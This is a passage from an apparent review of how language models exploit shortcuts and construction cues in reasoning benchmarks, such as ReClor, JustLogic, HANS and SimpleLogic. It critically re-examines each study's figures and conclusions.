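| Graduate students, everything | 63.0 | 57.1 | 67.2 |

The students did not find the easy set easier, so the models' higher scores on it had little to do with the difficulty of the logic. The student figures are rough, since ten students answered ten questions each. Seeing the passage added only 6 points to RoBERTa's score on the easy set but 17.5 on the hard set, which is decent evidence that the model used information from the passage when it couldn't guess the answer from the options. Earlier training on RACE, a set of school reading comprehension questions, raised the hard score by another 14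 points and the easy score by only 3.

But the options-only test removes the passage, so it can't show whether a model ignores the passage when it has one. In *Combating Short Circuit Behavior in Natural Language Reasoning*, Huang, Ren and Zhu proposed a "crossover" test that keeps the passage. They take a question the model has answered correctly and replace a wrong option with the correct option from another question. The right answer stays the same, and the question usually becomes easier for a person because the new option has nothing to do with the passage. But it becomes harder for a model that judges options by how much they look like correct answers, since two of them now do.

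On ReClor, the base-sized BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa models kept their answer on only 50.9%, 62.9% and 70.2% of the questions they had already answered correctly. This suggests that many of their correct answers did not depend on the passage.

Huang and colleagues then added crossover questions to the training data. The three scores rose to between 96% and 99%, but accuracy on the original ReClor questions hardly changed. BERT went from 45.6% to 47.0%, and the other two models lost a little. We would expect this if the models had learned to pick the option on the same topic as the passage. That strategy is enough to pass the crossover test but doesn't help with ordinary ReClor questions, where all four options are on topic.

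### Prior knowledge and construction cues

A model can answer without the premises for two reasons. It may have prior knowledge, learned from other text, of whether the query is true in the real world. Or it may have learned a construction cue, a pattern that the people or program behind the dataset left in the questions. Poliak and colleagues found both. In one dataset, their classifier correctly labelled experts as sentient and a campaign as not sentient, which is knowledge about the world. In another, many of the hypotheses labelled "not entailed" were ungrammatical because a program had swapped in unsuitable words, and the classifier seems to have used the bad grammar as a cue.

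Prior knowledge and dataset construction cues call for different tests. A large pretrained model already has prior knowledge, so one can measure its effect by asking the model questions without the premises. A construction cue is specific to one dataset, and a model usually has to train on that dataset to learn it.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran both kinds of test in *JustLogic*, adding the second in a 2026 revision. To test for prior knowledge, they gave GPT-4 and Llama3-70B the questions from several datasets without the premises, along with a few examples to show the format. They did not train either model on the datasets for this test. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

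| Dataset | Chance | GPT-4 | Llama3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LogiQA 2.0 | 25.0 | 52.1 | 48.3 |
| FOLIO | 33.3 | 40.0 | 43.3 |
| ProofWriter | 33.3 | 37.0 | 24.7 |
| JustLogic | 33.3 | 33.7 | 39.0 |

GPT-4 got more than half of the questions in LogiQA 2.0, which come from the Chinese civil service exam, right without the premises. That is more than the fine-tuned Flan-T5-large managed on the original LogiQA with the full questions. The result for FOLIO (2022), which has premises and conclusions written by experts, is less clear. One of its questions asks whether the United States won the most medals at the last summer Olympics, which a model may already know. But GPT-4 scored only 6.7 points above chance without the premises, and some of that margin could come from an uneven mix of labels, because the comparison is with chance and not with the majority class.

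The LogiQA result may also reflect information in the options, not just knowledge of facts. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) examined the written reasoning of 12 models that saw only the options. Some of their strategies were shallow, such as picking the one item that did not belong in a kitchen. Others were closer to what a sensible person would do, such as recalling relevant facts and eliminating options. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) compared 27 models on 15 benchmarks and found that large models did significantly better when they could reason after seeing the options than when they had to answer freely. A high options-only score therefore means that the benchmark is measuring something besides inference from the passage, though it is not always a sign of a crude shortcut.

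### The cues in JustLogic

JustLogic seemed to do well on the first test, at least with GPT-4. A program builds each of its 7,000 questions from seven standard forms of argument and fills them with random sentences from a large collection, such as "doors are solids". The answer depends only on the argument, so knowing that doors are solid doesn't help. Chen and colleagues checked the labels with truth tables and found that 99.6% were correct.

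In the second test, Chen and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the queries alone, and it got 63.2% of the test questions right, compared with 35.0% for the majority class. GPT-4, which also saw only the queries but had not trained on thousands of them, got 33.7%. An audit that used only GPT-4 would have missed that the answers can often be predicted from the queries. A text-to-text model fine-tuned on JustLogic would be in the classifier's position, since it would also have trained on the queries.

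The cause is how the program writes its queries. The query is the argument's conclusion for a True question and the negation of that conclusion for a False question. For an Uncertain question (JustLogic's name for Unknown), the program picks an unrelated sentence on the same topic. These rules leave two cues to the answer.

One cue is the template around the sentence. The program puts 94.2% of True queries and 99.1% of False queries into a phrase such as "The claim that … holds true", but only 37.9% of Uncertain queries. A rule that checks only for such a phrase can tell Uncertain queries from the others 84.6% of the time.

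The other cue is overlap with the premises. The sentence in a True or False query always occurs in the argument, while the sentence in an Uncertain query does not. The longest run of words that a query shares with the premises averages more than 10 words for True and False queries and 2.5 for Uncertain ones.

Chen and colleagues turned the overlap cue into a rule that involves no inference. If the query's sentence does not occur in the premises, the rule gives Uncertain. Otherwise, it chooses between True and False based on whether the query contains a negative phrase. The rule got 71.8% right from the text alone, and 79.6% when it could use the program's record of which sentences matched. The second score is higher than those of seven of the ten language models they tested.

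The negative phrase works as a cue because the program negates only 30% of its conclusions. The rule is right when the conclusion is positive, because the True query is then positive and the False query is negative, and it is wrong when the conclusion is negative. This would make it about 70% accurate on True and False questions, and the better version of the rule scored 71.8% and 71.4%.

### Did the language models use these cues?

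Chen and colleagues compared each model's overall score with its score on the questions that the overlap rule gets wrong. A model that relied on the same cues as the rule should do much worse on those questions. The middle column gives the score on True and False questions only.

| | All questions | True and False only | Where the rule is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 88.8 | 85.1 | 83.2 |
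| DeepSeek R1 | 80.9 | 74.2 | 66.2 |
| GPT-4o | 65.6 | 51.0 | 55.1 |
| Llama3-70B | 64.6 | 47.6 | 49.1 |
| People | 73.0 | 67.9 | 77.8 |

GPT-5.5 lost only 5.6 points, so it can't have depended much on the rule. Most of the weaker models lost more, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that the cues inflated those models' scores. That may be right, but the mix of labels could also explain the drops. More than 80% of the questions that the rule gets wrong are True or False ones, and all of the models do best on Uncertain questions. GPT-4o, for instance, answered Uncertain 55% of the time, although only 35% of the questions have that label. It scored 55.1% where the rule is wrong, which is higher than its 51.0% on True and False questions overall. Much of its drop could therefore come from answering Uncertain when it can't find a proof, without any use of the overlap cue.

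In another check, GPT-4o-mini and Llama3-8B received each query with the premises from a different question. The correct answer is then Uncertain, but a model that relied on the query alone would still recover many of the original labels. GPT-4o-mini answered Uncertain every time, and Llama3-8B matched the original labels in 37.0% of cases, barely more than the 35.0% it would get by always answering Uncertain. This is good evidence against the template cue, but it doesn't rule out the overlap cue, because a model that looks for the query's sentence in the wrong premises would not find it and would also answer Uncertain.

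None of these checks involved a model fine-tuned on JustLogic, which would have had far more opportunity to learn the cues.

### Why a low score does not clear a dataset

A partial-input baseline can find only the cues in the part of the input it sees. Feng and colleagues demonstrated this with altered versions of SNLI. In one, they made three copies of each example, gave each copy a different label, and replaced its premise with the name of that label. A hypothesis-only classifier can't beat chance on this version because every hypothesis appears equally often with all three labels, but a model that sees the premise can get every answer right by copying it.

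A premise-only classifier would detect that trick, so they also built a version that neither a premise-only nor a hypothesis-only classifier can detect. They put one code word in the premise and another in the hypothesis. When the premise contains A, B in the hypothesis means entailment, F means contradiction and D means neutral. Other code words in the premise change what these letters mean, so the label can always be determined from the two words together but not from either one alone.

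The same thing happens in real data. Feng and colleagues trained a BERT classifier on SNLI hypotheses and got 70.1% right. When they added just the last noun of the premise, accuracy rose to 74.6%, so the extra word let the classifier solve about 15% of the questions that had seemed free of cues. In one of these, the noun was "camera" and the hypothesis was that a young boy is crying. No one could infer a contradiction from that, but children near a camera tend to be smiling in the training captions, and the classifier had learned to associate "camera" and "crying" with contradiction.

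Finding the overlap cue in JustLogic also requires both the query and the premises, but a classifier given both can still miss it. When Chen and colleagues gave simple word-based classifiers the premises and the query together, they got 37% to 38% right, compared with 63.2% from the query alone. These classifiers treated all the words as one collection, so they could not tell which words came from the query or whether a whole sentence occurred twice. A low score can therefore mean that the classifier was too weak to find a cue that a better model would learn easily.

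Building a dataset to defeat such classifiers has the same limitation. SWAG, a multiple-choice dataset, uses wrong answers chosen to make a set of partial-input and other simple classifiers fail. Feng and colleagues point out that BERT then solved it easily with the full input, so questions that defeated the simple classifiers were still easy for a stronger model.

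## Do models match wording instead of following the rule?

The overlap cue in JustLogic is one case of a more general shortcut. If most true conclusions repeat the words of their premises, a model can score well by answering True, or entailment, when it finds repeated words. But shared words don't determine who did what to whom, or whether a rule's condition is met.

### Three heuristics in HANS

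McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a question set called HANS to test for this shortcut in natural language inference. HANS targets three heuristics, or rules of thumb, that each make a model answer "entailment" too often.

| Heuristic | Assumes that the premise entails any hypothesis that is | Premise | Hypothesis that does not follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | made of words from the premise | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
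| Subsequence | an unbroken run of words in the premise | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| Constituent | a complete grammatical unit of the premise | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

Models could do well on the training data by using these heuristics. In MNLI, McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 training examples that support the lexical overlap heuristic and only 261 that contradict it. In 133 of the 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could learn to answer "contradiction" in those cases and keep the overlap heuristic for everything else.

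HANS has 30,000 examples, all generated from templates. The heuristics give the right answer in half of them. The words are interchangeable (a doctor is as likely to pay an actor as the reverse), so knowledge of the world doesn't help.

McCoy and colleagues tested four models trained on MNLI, none of them text-to-text. The best was BERT, which scored 84% on MNLI. On HANS, it got 95% to 99% right where the heuristics give the right answer. Where they fail, it got 16% right for lexical overlap, 4% for subsequences and 16% for constituents, although guessing would give 50%. In nearly all of its mistakes, BERT predicted entailment where there was none, so it was not simply guessing, even though its average over the whole of HANS was about 55%. Crowdworkers did about equally well on both kinds of example, getting 75% of the entailments and 77% of the non-entailments right, and three linguists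 averaged 97% overall.

HANS contains no examples with little word overlap, so these scores alone would also fit a model that answers "entailment" to any short, simple sentence pair. The imbalance in MNLI makes overlap the more likely explanation.

Given "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced", BERT rejected "The doctor resigned" about half the time, but it never rejected "The lawyer danced". It accepted the conclusion of the conditional without evidence that the condition was true, the same mistake RoBERTa made on Clark and colleagues' largest circuit rulebase.

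### What more training changed

McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 examples like those in HANS to the MNLI training data, an increase of about 8%. BERT's score on every part of HANS rose to 100%. It could have learned either to use sentence structure or to recognize the templates, so they repeated the experiment with some kinds of sentence left out of training.

BERT's accuracy on misleading sentences with relative clauses rose from 18% to 84%, even though it had not trained on any. But when the only passives in its training data were ones that entail the hypothesis, it got 0% of the misleading passives right, and when the only passives were misleading ones, it got 0% of the entailments right. The extra data had apparently replaced one shortcut with another by teaching BERT to link the passive form itself to a label.

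McCoy and colleagues blame the training data more than the architecture. Other research had found that the same version of BERT was good at subject-verb agreement, which requires telling subjects from objects. BERT therefore probably had the grammatical information but had not learned from MNLI to use it.

Some of the preference for overlapping wording probably comes from pretraining, because a model can show it after fine-tuning on too few examples to learn much about the statistics of MNLI. In *Are Prompt-based Models Clueless?*, Kavumba, Takahashi and Oda (2022) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on only 48 examples, 16 per label. The model answered by filling in a missing word from its normal vocabulary, much as T5 does. After training on examples from MNLI, it got 98.7% right on HANS where overlap gives the right answer and 7.4% where it misleads. With examples from SNLI, the scores were 91.3%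 and 31.7%.

### Larger models on HANS

Models that answer from a prompt, without fine-tuning, vary widely. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, gave several of them 3,000 HANS examples for each heuristic. The table compares three of these models with the original BERT. The scores are percentages for answers given without written-out reasoning.

| Model | Heuristic is right | Overlap misleads | Subsequence misleads | Constituent misleads |
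|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned on MNLI | 95–99 | 16 | 4 | 16 |
| Llama 2 13B | 96–100 | 42 | 6 | 1 |
| Gemini-Pro | 78–89 | 98 | 49 | 47 |
| GPT-4 | 96–97 | 100 | 74 | 80 |

By 2023, the best models had no trouble with simple overlap but still made a fair number of mistakes on the narrower heuristics. HANS had been public for four years, so some of the improvement could have come from training on its templates.

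Adding three ordinary MNLI examples to the prompt lowered Llama 2 70B's scores on the misleading examples from 35–54% to 2–4%. With only three examples, their particular labels may have caused the drop. Still, like the RoBERTa result, this result suggests that a few typical examples can bring out a preference the model already has.

### Rewording the premises of a rule

HANS tests grammar more than rules. In *Can Pretrained Language Models (Yet) Reason Deductively?*, Yuan, Hu and colleagues (2022) tested models on a simple rule: if a bird can fly and a raven is a bird, then a raven can fly. They fine-tuned several versions of BERT and RoBERTa, but no text-to-text models.

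The researchers used two datasets. Leap-of-Thought has about 31,000 training questions, which a program built from databases of general knowledge, and its premises include irrelevant statements. WD has about 4,100 training questions, which the researchers made from Wikidata. Some models judged whether a conclusion was true, and others filled in the missing word in a sentence such as "A ___ can fly". After fine-tuning the models, the researchers reworded the premises of the test questions in three ways. They replaced words with random synonyms in one test and used a different automatic paraphrasing system in each of the other two. The second system changes the sentence structure more. In a fourth test, they left the premises alone and inserted "not" into the conclusion.

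| Change | BERT, true or false | RoBERTa-large, true or false | BERT, missing word (Leap-of-Thought) | BERT, missing word (WD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.7 | 99.4 | 99.7 | 100 |
| Synonyms | 84.5 | 94.3 | 64.7 | 62.4 |
| First paraphraser | 83.9 | 87.2 | 51.0 | 51.3 |
| Second paraphraser | 71.1 | 79.0 | 0.6 | 31.2 |
| "Not" in the conclusion | 9.3 | 35.9 | – | – |

On the true-or-false questions, BERT lost about 10 points with synonyms, 11 and 24 points with the paraphrases, and 85 points with "not". The last drop is the easiest to interpret because inserting "not" reverses the correct answer. A model that ignored the word completely would have scored 5.3%, and BERT scored 9.3%.

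The drops for synonyms and paraphrases are harder to interpret, because the changes sometimes made the question unfair. The program picked synonyms at random from WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning and lists "shuttlecock" as a synonym of "bird". If the program replaces "bird" in only one of two premises, a reader who doesn't know that the two words can mean the same thing can't connect the premises. Automatic paraphrases can also change the meaning of a sentence.

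Another problem with the missing-word questions, which Yuan and colleagues acknowledge, is that only the original word counts as correct. If a synonym replaces "raven" in the premises, a model that correctly copies the synonym is marked wrong. This probably explains much of why synonyms lowered the missing-word models' scores by more than 35 points but the true-or-false model's by only 10.

The flaws in the test don't fully explain BERT's 0.6% with the second paraphraser. BERT scored 5.8% on the same questions before any fine-tuning, and the flaws were the same both times, so fine-tuning must have made it worse at handling the reworded premises. It had probably learned something tied to the standard sentence patterns. Fine-tuning also damaged BERT's general knowledge of language. BERT completed "a flea is a parasitic ___" with "insect" before fine-tuning, but one of the fine-tuned versions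 wrote "drone". Some of the failures with synonyms may therefore come from lost vocabulary rather than a failure to apply the rule.

### Flan-T5, BART, BERT and Qwen3 compared

A cleaner approach is to replace each adjective in a problem with a random string, which leaves no synonyms to misjudge.

In *Causal Reasoning Favors Encoders*, Roy, M and colleagues (2025) did this with four fine-tuned models, two of them text-to-text. They expected encoders to have an advantage because every word piece in an encoder can draw on the whole text at every layer, while a piece in a decoder-only model can draw only on the pieces before it.

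The problems follow the format of SimpleLogic, a closed class of simple problems that Zhang and colleagues defined. One problem states that Batman is kind and generous, that being kind and generous implies being helpful, and that being helpful implies being friendly. It then asks whether Batman is friendly. The training set has 40,000 problems in ordinary words, 5,000 at each depth from 0 to 7. The two test sets each have 300 problems at every depth from 0 to 11, one in ordinary words and the other in strings such as "a#d}" and "y_hu]". The models trained on the chain of proof steps as well as the label, though BERT has no decoder to write such a chain.

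The table gives accuracy in percent and the AUC, which is the probability that a model gives a random True problem a higher score than a random False one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| | Flan-T5 Base | BART-Base | BERT-Base | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type | text-to-text | text-to-text | encoder | decoder-only |
| Ordinary words, all depths | 76 | 74 | 71 | 73 |
| Ordinary words, depths 8–11 | 58 | 63 | 57 | 58 |
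| Random strings, all depths | 54 | 55 | 61 | 53 |
| AUC, ordinary words | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| AUC, random strings | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Roy and colleagues conclude that fine-tuned encoders and encoder-decoder models such as T5 generalise more robustly than decoder-only models. Their results for the two text-to-text models don't support this. When random strings replaced the words, Flan-T5 lost 22 points and BART lost 19, about the same as the decoder-only Qwen3, which lost 20. All three ended up at the level of a model that always answers True, which would score 54% because every depth-0 problem is True and the other depths are evenly split.

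On deeper problems in ordinary words (depths 8 to 11), BART did best, but Qwen3 matched Flan-T5 and was slightly ahead of BERT. These results don't show a general advantage for encoders either.

BERT's results support the claim more strongly, since it lost only 10 points and had the highest AUC on ordinary words. Its accuracy on ordinary words was low partly because it answered True too often, so it separated True from False problems better than its 71% suggests. But on random strings, its AUC was the same as Qwen3's.

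Qwen3's AUC of 0.50 on ordinary words is hard to believe. The model correctly labelled 75% of the False problems and 72% of the True ones, and a score that produced those answers could not have an AUC that low. The AUC must have been computed from a different score, so it isn't good evidence that Qwen3 was guessing.

Models that generate text can also lose accuracy because of badly formatted answers. BERT always chooses one of the two labels, but the others can write something with no usable label, which counts as wrong. Flan-T5's precision and recall imply that this happened in about 19% of its outputs on random strings. Replacing those outputs with random guesses would raise its accuracy to about 63%, slightly above BERT's. The same correction would raise Qwen3's accuracy on ordinary words to about 78%, the highest of the four models. The ranking therefore depends heavily on how one scores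 badly formatted answers.

There is also reason to doubt that BERT's steadiness comes from applying rules. A model that applies rules should do best on one-step problems. When the problems were written in ordinary words, BERT got 65% of the one-step problems right, compared with 80% of the three-step problems. It labeled about two thirds of the one-step False problems True. Many False problems contain a rule whose conclusion matches the query but which has an unmet condition, so BERT may have been accepting conclusions without checking the conditions, as it did on HANS.

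Roy and colleagues also measured how sharply the path of a model's internal states bends as it works through a problem. This curvature stayed most similar across depths 6 to 11 in BERT and least similar in Qwen3. They interpret stable curvature as a sign that the model keeps applying the same rule. But BERT was right only 57% of the time at depths 8 to 11, so its stable curvature did not reflect reliable inference.

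Even a clear win for BERT would be weak evidence about encoders in general, because the comparison has only one fine-tuned decoder-only model, which differs from the others in size and pretraining as well as architecture. None of the four models had mastered the task, either. At depths 1 to 7, which the training covered, they averaged between 76% and 83% in ordinary words, far below the 99% that RoBERTa reached on RuleTaker.

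### Do random strings test logic or tokenisation?

Before a language model processes a text, a tokeniser splits it into pieces from a fixed list. A common word like "kind" is usually a single piece, while "a#d}" takes several. Random strings thus make a problem longer, and the model has to compare several pieces to tell whether two strings are the same. If the list lacks one of the characters, the tokeniser may encode two different strings identically. A model that has learned a rule could therefore still fail on problems with random strings.

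The depth-0 problems help to separate the two explanations. In each one, the query repeats one of the facts, so the problem requires no rules and tests whether a model can recognise a string it has just read. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at three depths.

| | Flan-T5 Base | BART-Base | BERT-Base | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth 0, ordinary words | 99.7 | 99.3 | 97.7 | 88.0 |
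| Depth 0, random strings | 99.3 | 100 | 90.3 | 76.3 |
| Depth 1, ordinary words | 90.7 | 98.3 | 65.3 | 90.0 |
| Depth 1, random strings | 82.3 | 52.3 | 68.3 | 71.0 |
| Depth 3, ordinary words | 85.3 | 78.0 | 79.7 | 84.0 |
| Depth 3, random strings | 62.0 | 50.0 | 69.7 | 47.0 |

BART is the most revealing case. It recognised every repeated string at depth 0, and it wasn't simply answering True every time, since it did so on only 29% of one-step problems. Yet its accuracy on one-step problems fell from 98% to 52%. BART could match random strings but could not reliably apply even one rule to them. Tokenisation problems might still add up when a model has to make several matches at once, but it's hard to see how they could reduce BART from near-perfect accuracy to guessing on one-step problems. Its success on those problems seems to have depended on the ordinary words.

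Flan-T5's accuracy declined more gradually. On problems with random strings, when its output contained a usable label, that label was right for about 87% of one-step problems, 79% of two-step problems and 74% of three-step problems. This is modest evidence that it had learned something about applying rules that carried over to unfamiliar strings. It is also what we would expect if each extra comparison of such strings added some errors. But random strings remove only the cues that depend on particular words, so Flan-T5 could still have used others, such as the number of rules.

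Qwen3 had trouble even at depth 0, where it lost 12 points, so tokenisation or formatting probably accounts for some of its decline.

Several large models took the same tests without fine-tuning. GPT-5 scored 100%, after rounding, on both ordinary words and random strings, so the problems are still solvable with random strings. However, it wrote out its reasoning and took about 90 hours on a test set that the fine-tuned BART finished in minutes. GPT-4.1 scored much lower, about 64% on ordinary words and 65% on random strings, so the strings didn't reduce its accuracy.

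Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 93% to 65% with random strings, but the drop may have little to do with either logic or vocabulary. The model got only about 45% of the random-string problems right at depth 0, where it just had to find the query among the facts, but over 70% at depth 1. Roy and colleagues counted every failed call to a model as an answer of False. If about half of the calls had failed, Claude would have missed about half of the True problems and got nearly all of the False ones right, which is close to its actual scores.

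The random words that Clark and colleagues used in RuleTaker don't settle the question, because their model had trained on those words. A better test would use ordinary words that are missing from the fine-tuning data and that the tokeniser keeps whole. If a model's accuracy fell as much with those words as with random strings, tokenisation could not be the reason for the drop.

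## Can computer-generated logic problems give away their answers?

Computer-generated logic problems contain cues to their answers, even though programs don't have the writing habits of crowdworkers. A problem's overall structure can give away its answer, and so can its wording.

Some cues are mistakes in how the problems were generated. In PARARULE Plus, a set of computer-generated reasoning problems, every query had the form "A is B?" if its answer was "true" and "A is not B?" if its answer was "false". *Reasoning Bias of Next Token Prediction Training* (2025) reports that transformers easily reached 100% on it by learning to detect "not". The researchers then rewrote some of the generator's rules and added four new ones so that the form of the query no longer gave away the answer.

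Zhang and colleagues found a cue that is harder to remove because it comes from the logic itself. They call it a statistical feature, meaning a count or average over the whole problem that correlates with the label.

### SimpleLogic

Zhang and colleagues designed SimpleLogic, a class of problems so simple that neither difficult language nor missing knowledge could explain a model's failure. Every problem is about a person called Alice and has facts such as "Alice is smart", rules such as "If smart and cautious, then sad", and a query such as "Alice is sad". The query is True if the facts and rules prove it, and False otherwise.

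Each rule is a definite clause, meaning it has one to three conditions joined by "and", and one conclusion. There is no "not" or "or", and forward chaining always finds the answer quickly. The adjectives come from a list of 150, and their meanings don't matter.

The size limits described earlier make the number of possible problems finite but still very large, about 10³⁶⁰ according to *Symbolic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (Van den Broeck, 2024).

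For a True query, the reasoning depth is the depth of the shallowest proof. A False query has no proof, so Zhang and colleagues consider every attempted proof, find the shallowest point at which each one fails, and use the depth of the deepest of these points.

### A BERT that solves the problems by design

Zhang and colleagues set the parameters of a BERT model by hand so that it performs forward chaining, using only a small part of the model.

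BERT-base stores 768 numbers for each word piece at each layer. The construction uses 256 of them to hold one rule, with 64 for each of the three conditions and 64 for the conclusion. In each group of 64, the first 63 identify an adjective and the last records whether the model has proved it yet.

The first layer converts the text into this format. It pads short rules with conditions that are always true, and treats a fact as a rule with only such conditions. It stores the query Q as the rule "if Q, then Q" at the classification symbol, where BERT's output layer reads the answer.

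Each of the following layers performs one step of forward chaining, in two parts. In the first part, three attention heads handle one condition each. A head compares its condition with the conclusions of all the rules and copies the truth value from a match, giving preference to a match that is already proved. A proved condition then has a value of at least 0.8, and an unproved one has a value of at most 0.2. In the second part, the layer adds up the three values to get s and computes a new truth value for the rule's conclusion:

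new value = 10 × [max(0, s − 2.3) − max(0, s − 2.4)]

The rule fires only when all three of its conditions hold. If they do, s is at least 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 and the new value is 1. If any condition fails, s is at most 1 + 1 + 0.2 = 2.2 and the new value is 0.

The first layer reads the problem and the last one outputs the answer, so a model with n layers can perform n − 2 steps. BERT-base has 12 layers and can perform 10 steps, four more than SimpleLogic requires. Zhang and colleagues programmed this version, and it solved every problem up to depth 10. The model is large enough, so if a trained BERT fails on SimpleLogic, the data or the training process must be the cause.

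### Two ways to generate the same problems

Zhang and colleagues call the two generators mentioned earlier Rule-Priority and Label-Priority. Rule-Priority chooses how many adjectives, facts and rules a problem will have, so that small problems are well represented, and then fills them in at random. It picks a random adjective as the query and uses forward chaining to find the label. It might, for example, produce this problem:

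- Facts: Alice is brave. Alice is calm.
- Rules: If brave, then eager. If brave and calm, then funny. If angry, then dull.

Forward chaining proves "eager" and "funny" but not "angry" or "dull", so the query "Alice is funny" has the label True and "Alice is dull" has the label False.

Label-Priority first labels each adjective True or False. It might label "brave", "calm", "eager" and "funny" True and "angry" and "dull" False. It then arranges the adjectives in layers, say with "brave", "calm" and "angry" at the bottom and the others above. Each adjective above the bottom layer gets a rule whose conditions come from the layer below and have the same label as the adjective. So "funny" could get "If brave and calm, then funny", and "dull" could get "If angry, then dull". The True adjectives in the bottom layer become the facts. Finally, the program adds other rules at random, but leaves out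 any, such as "If brave, then dull", that would prove a False adjective from True ones.

Both methods can produce the problem above, but they differ in which kinds of problem they commonly produce. In Label-Priority problems, a False adjective above the bottom layer normally has a rule that concludes it. In Rule-Priority problems with few rules, many adjectives have no such rule, so a model can often recognise a False query just by finding no rule that concludes it.

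### A model trained on one set fails on the other

Zhang and colleagues trained one BERT-base model on Rule-Priority problems, another on Label-Priority problems and a third on a mixture. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at each reasoning depth.

| Trained on | Tested on | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-Priority | Rule-Priority | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 98.3 | 97.5 | 95.5 |
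| Rule-Priority | Label-Priority | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 96.0 | 90.4 | 75.0 | 57.3 |
| Label-Priority | Label-Priority | 100 | 100 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Label-Priority | Rule-Priority | 97.3 | 66.9 | 53.0 | 54.2 | 59.5 | 65.6 | 69.2 |
| Both | Both | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.4 | 98.8 | 98.1 | 95.6 |
| Both | Altered Label-Priority | 98.1 | 97.2 | 92.5 | 80.3 | 65.8 | 55.6 | 55.2 |

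Each model was almost perfect on new problems from its own generator. On problems from the other generator, where random guessing would give 50%, the Rule-Priority model's accuracy fell to 57.3% at depth 6, and the Label-Priority model's had already fallen to 53.0% at depth 2.

The Rule-Priority model did worse as the problems got deeper, but probably not because it had learned to infer and could manage only a few steps. It got 95.5% of the depth-6 problems from its own generator right, and those need just as many steps. The Label-Priority model did better at depth 6 than at depth 2 on the other generator's problems. A model that could manage only a few steps would do worse at depth 6, so some of the Label-Priority model's correct answers on deep problems probably didn't come from following the chain.

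Training on both kinds of problem didn't solve this. When Zhang and colleagues changed Label-Priority slightly so that adjectives tended to have more alternative proofs, the model trained on the mixture answered only 55.2% of depth-6 problems correctly.

These results are strong evidence that BERT had not learned a procedure that works across the whole problem space, but weaker evidence that it had learned no inference at all, since the Rule-Priority model still scored at least 96% on Label-Priority problems up to depth 3. Schlegel and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in the same year using other kinds of logic problems, where their models tended to fit patterns created by the generator's settings instead of learning a general method.

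### Why more rules make a query easier to prove

Zhang and colleagues traced part of the failure to the number of rules. This number predicts the label because of a property of the logic called monotonicity of entailment, which means that adding facts or rules to a theory never undoes a proof.

In the example above, the theory proves four of the six adjectives. If we add the rule "If eager, then angry", it also proves "angry", and from that "dull", which makes all six. Adding a rule doesn't always increase the number of provable adjectives, but it can never reduce it. So if a program picks its queries at random, the answer True tends to become more common as the number of rules increases.

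In the Rule-Priority data, the answer is True for 49.9% of problems with 38 rules and 92.7% of problems with 80 rules. A model could therefore get most of the 80-rule problems right by counting the rules and ignoring their content.

The link between the number of rules and the label doesn't depend on anyone's habits, unlike the cues in SNLI, which came from how people wrote the hypotheses. Zhang and colleagues found that True also became more common with more rules in Label-Priority data and in a uniform random sample, but the exact relationship differed each time. A model that had learned the relationship in one dataset would therefore make mistakes on another.

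They argue that every dataset will have this pattern unless someone deliberately designs the dataset to avoid it. This is reasonable but doesn't strictly follow from monotonicity, which is about how a theory relates to a longer version of itself. A dataset contains many unrelated theories, and a generator could, for instance, include fewer facts in theories with more rules.

The argument also depends on SimpleLogic having no "not". With negation in a closed world, an extra rule can undo a conclusion. For example, if the new rule proves that Anna is young, the rule "If someone is not young then they are loud" no longer applies to her.

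The number of rules is just one of many possible features. More facts also make a query more likely to be True, since a fact is effectively a rule without conditions. Zhang and colleagues define another feature, the branching factor, as

b = (number of facts + total length of the rules) / (number of facts + number of rules)

A rule's length is the number of adjectives in it, including the one in its conclusion. The example has two facts and rules of length 2, 3 and 2, so b = (2 + 7)/(2 + 3) = 1.8. Rules with more conditions are harder to satisfy, and in the Rule-Priority data, True becomes less common as b increases. A model could also combine several such features, or use one too complicated for a person to think of.

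### What happened after removing one feature

To test whether BERT was using the number of rules, Zhang and colleagues made a balanced version of the Rule-Priority data, in which half of the problems with any given number of rules are True.

They generated ten times as many problems, about 5.6 million, and selected a balanced set with the original size and mix of rule counts. They did this only for problems with up to 80 rules, which make up 90% of the data. Deleting the surplus problems from the original set would have made large problems very rare, cutting the number with 80 rules from 2,322 to 339 while leaving 6,822 of the 6,860 with 38 rules.

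The table shows the percentage of correct answers at depth 6.

| Trained on | Tested on Rule-Priority | Tested on balanced Rule-Priority | Tested on Label-Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-Priority | 95.5 | 88.3 | 57.3 |
| Balanced Rule-Priority | 97.0 | 94.4 | 68.1 |

The model trained on ordinary Rule-Priority data lost 7.2 points when the number of rules no longer helped predict the answer. Zhang and colleagues conclude that only its use of this feature can explain the drop. But the model trained on balanced data also did 2.6 points worse on the balanced test than on the ordinary one, so the balanced problems may be slightly harder for other reasons. Use of the feature probably explains most of the drop, but not all of it.

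Balancing the training data also raised accuracy on Label-Priority problems from 57.3% to 68.1%. This suggests that the feature had made it harder for BERT to learn a more general method. Alternatively, BERT may have improved because the balanced data gave it more practice on difficult problems, such as False ones with many rules.

Even so, balancing removed only about a quarter of the difference between the model's scores on the two generators' problems, which fell from 38.2 points to 28.9. Zhang and colleagues attribute the rest to other statistical features. This is plausible, but they tested the effect of removing only one feature.

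### The same test with T5

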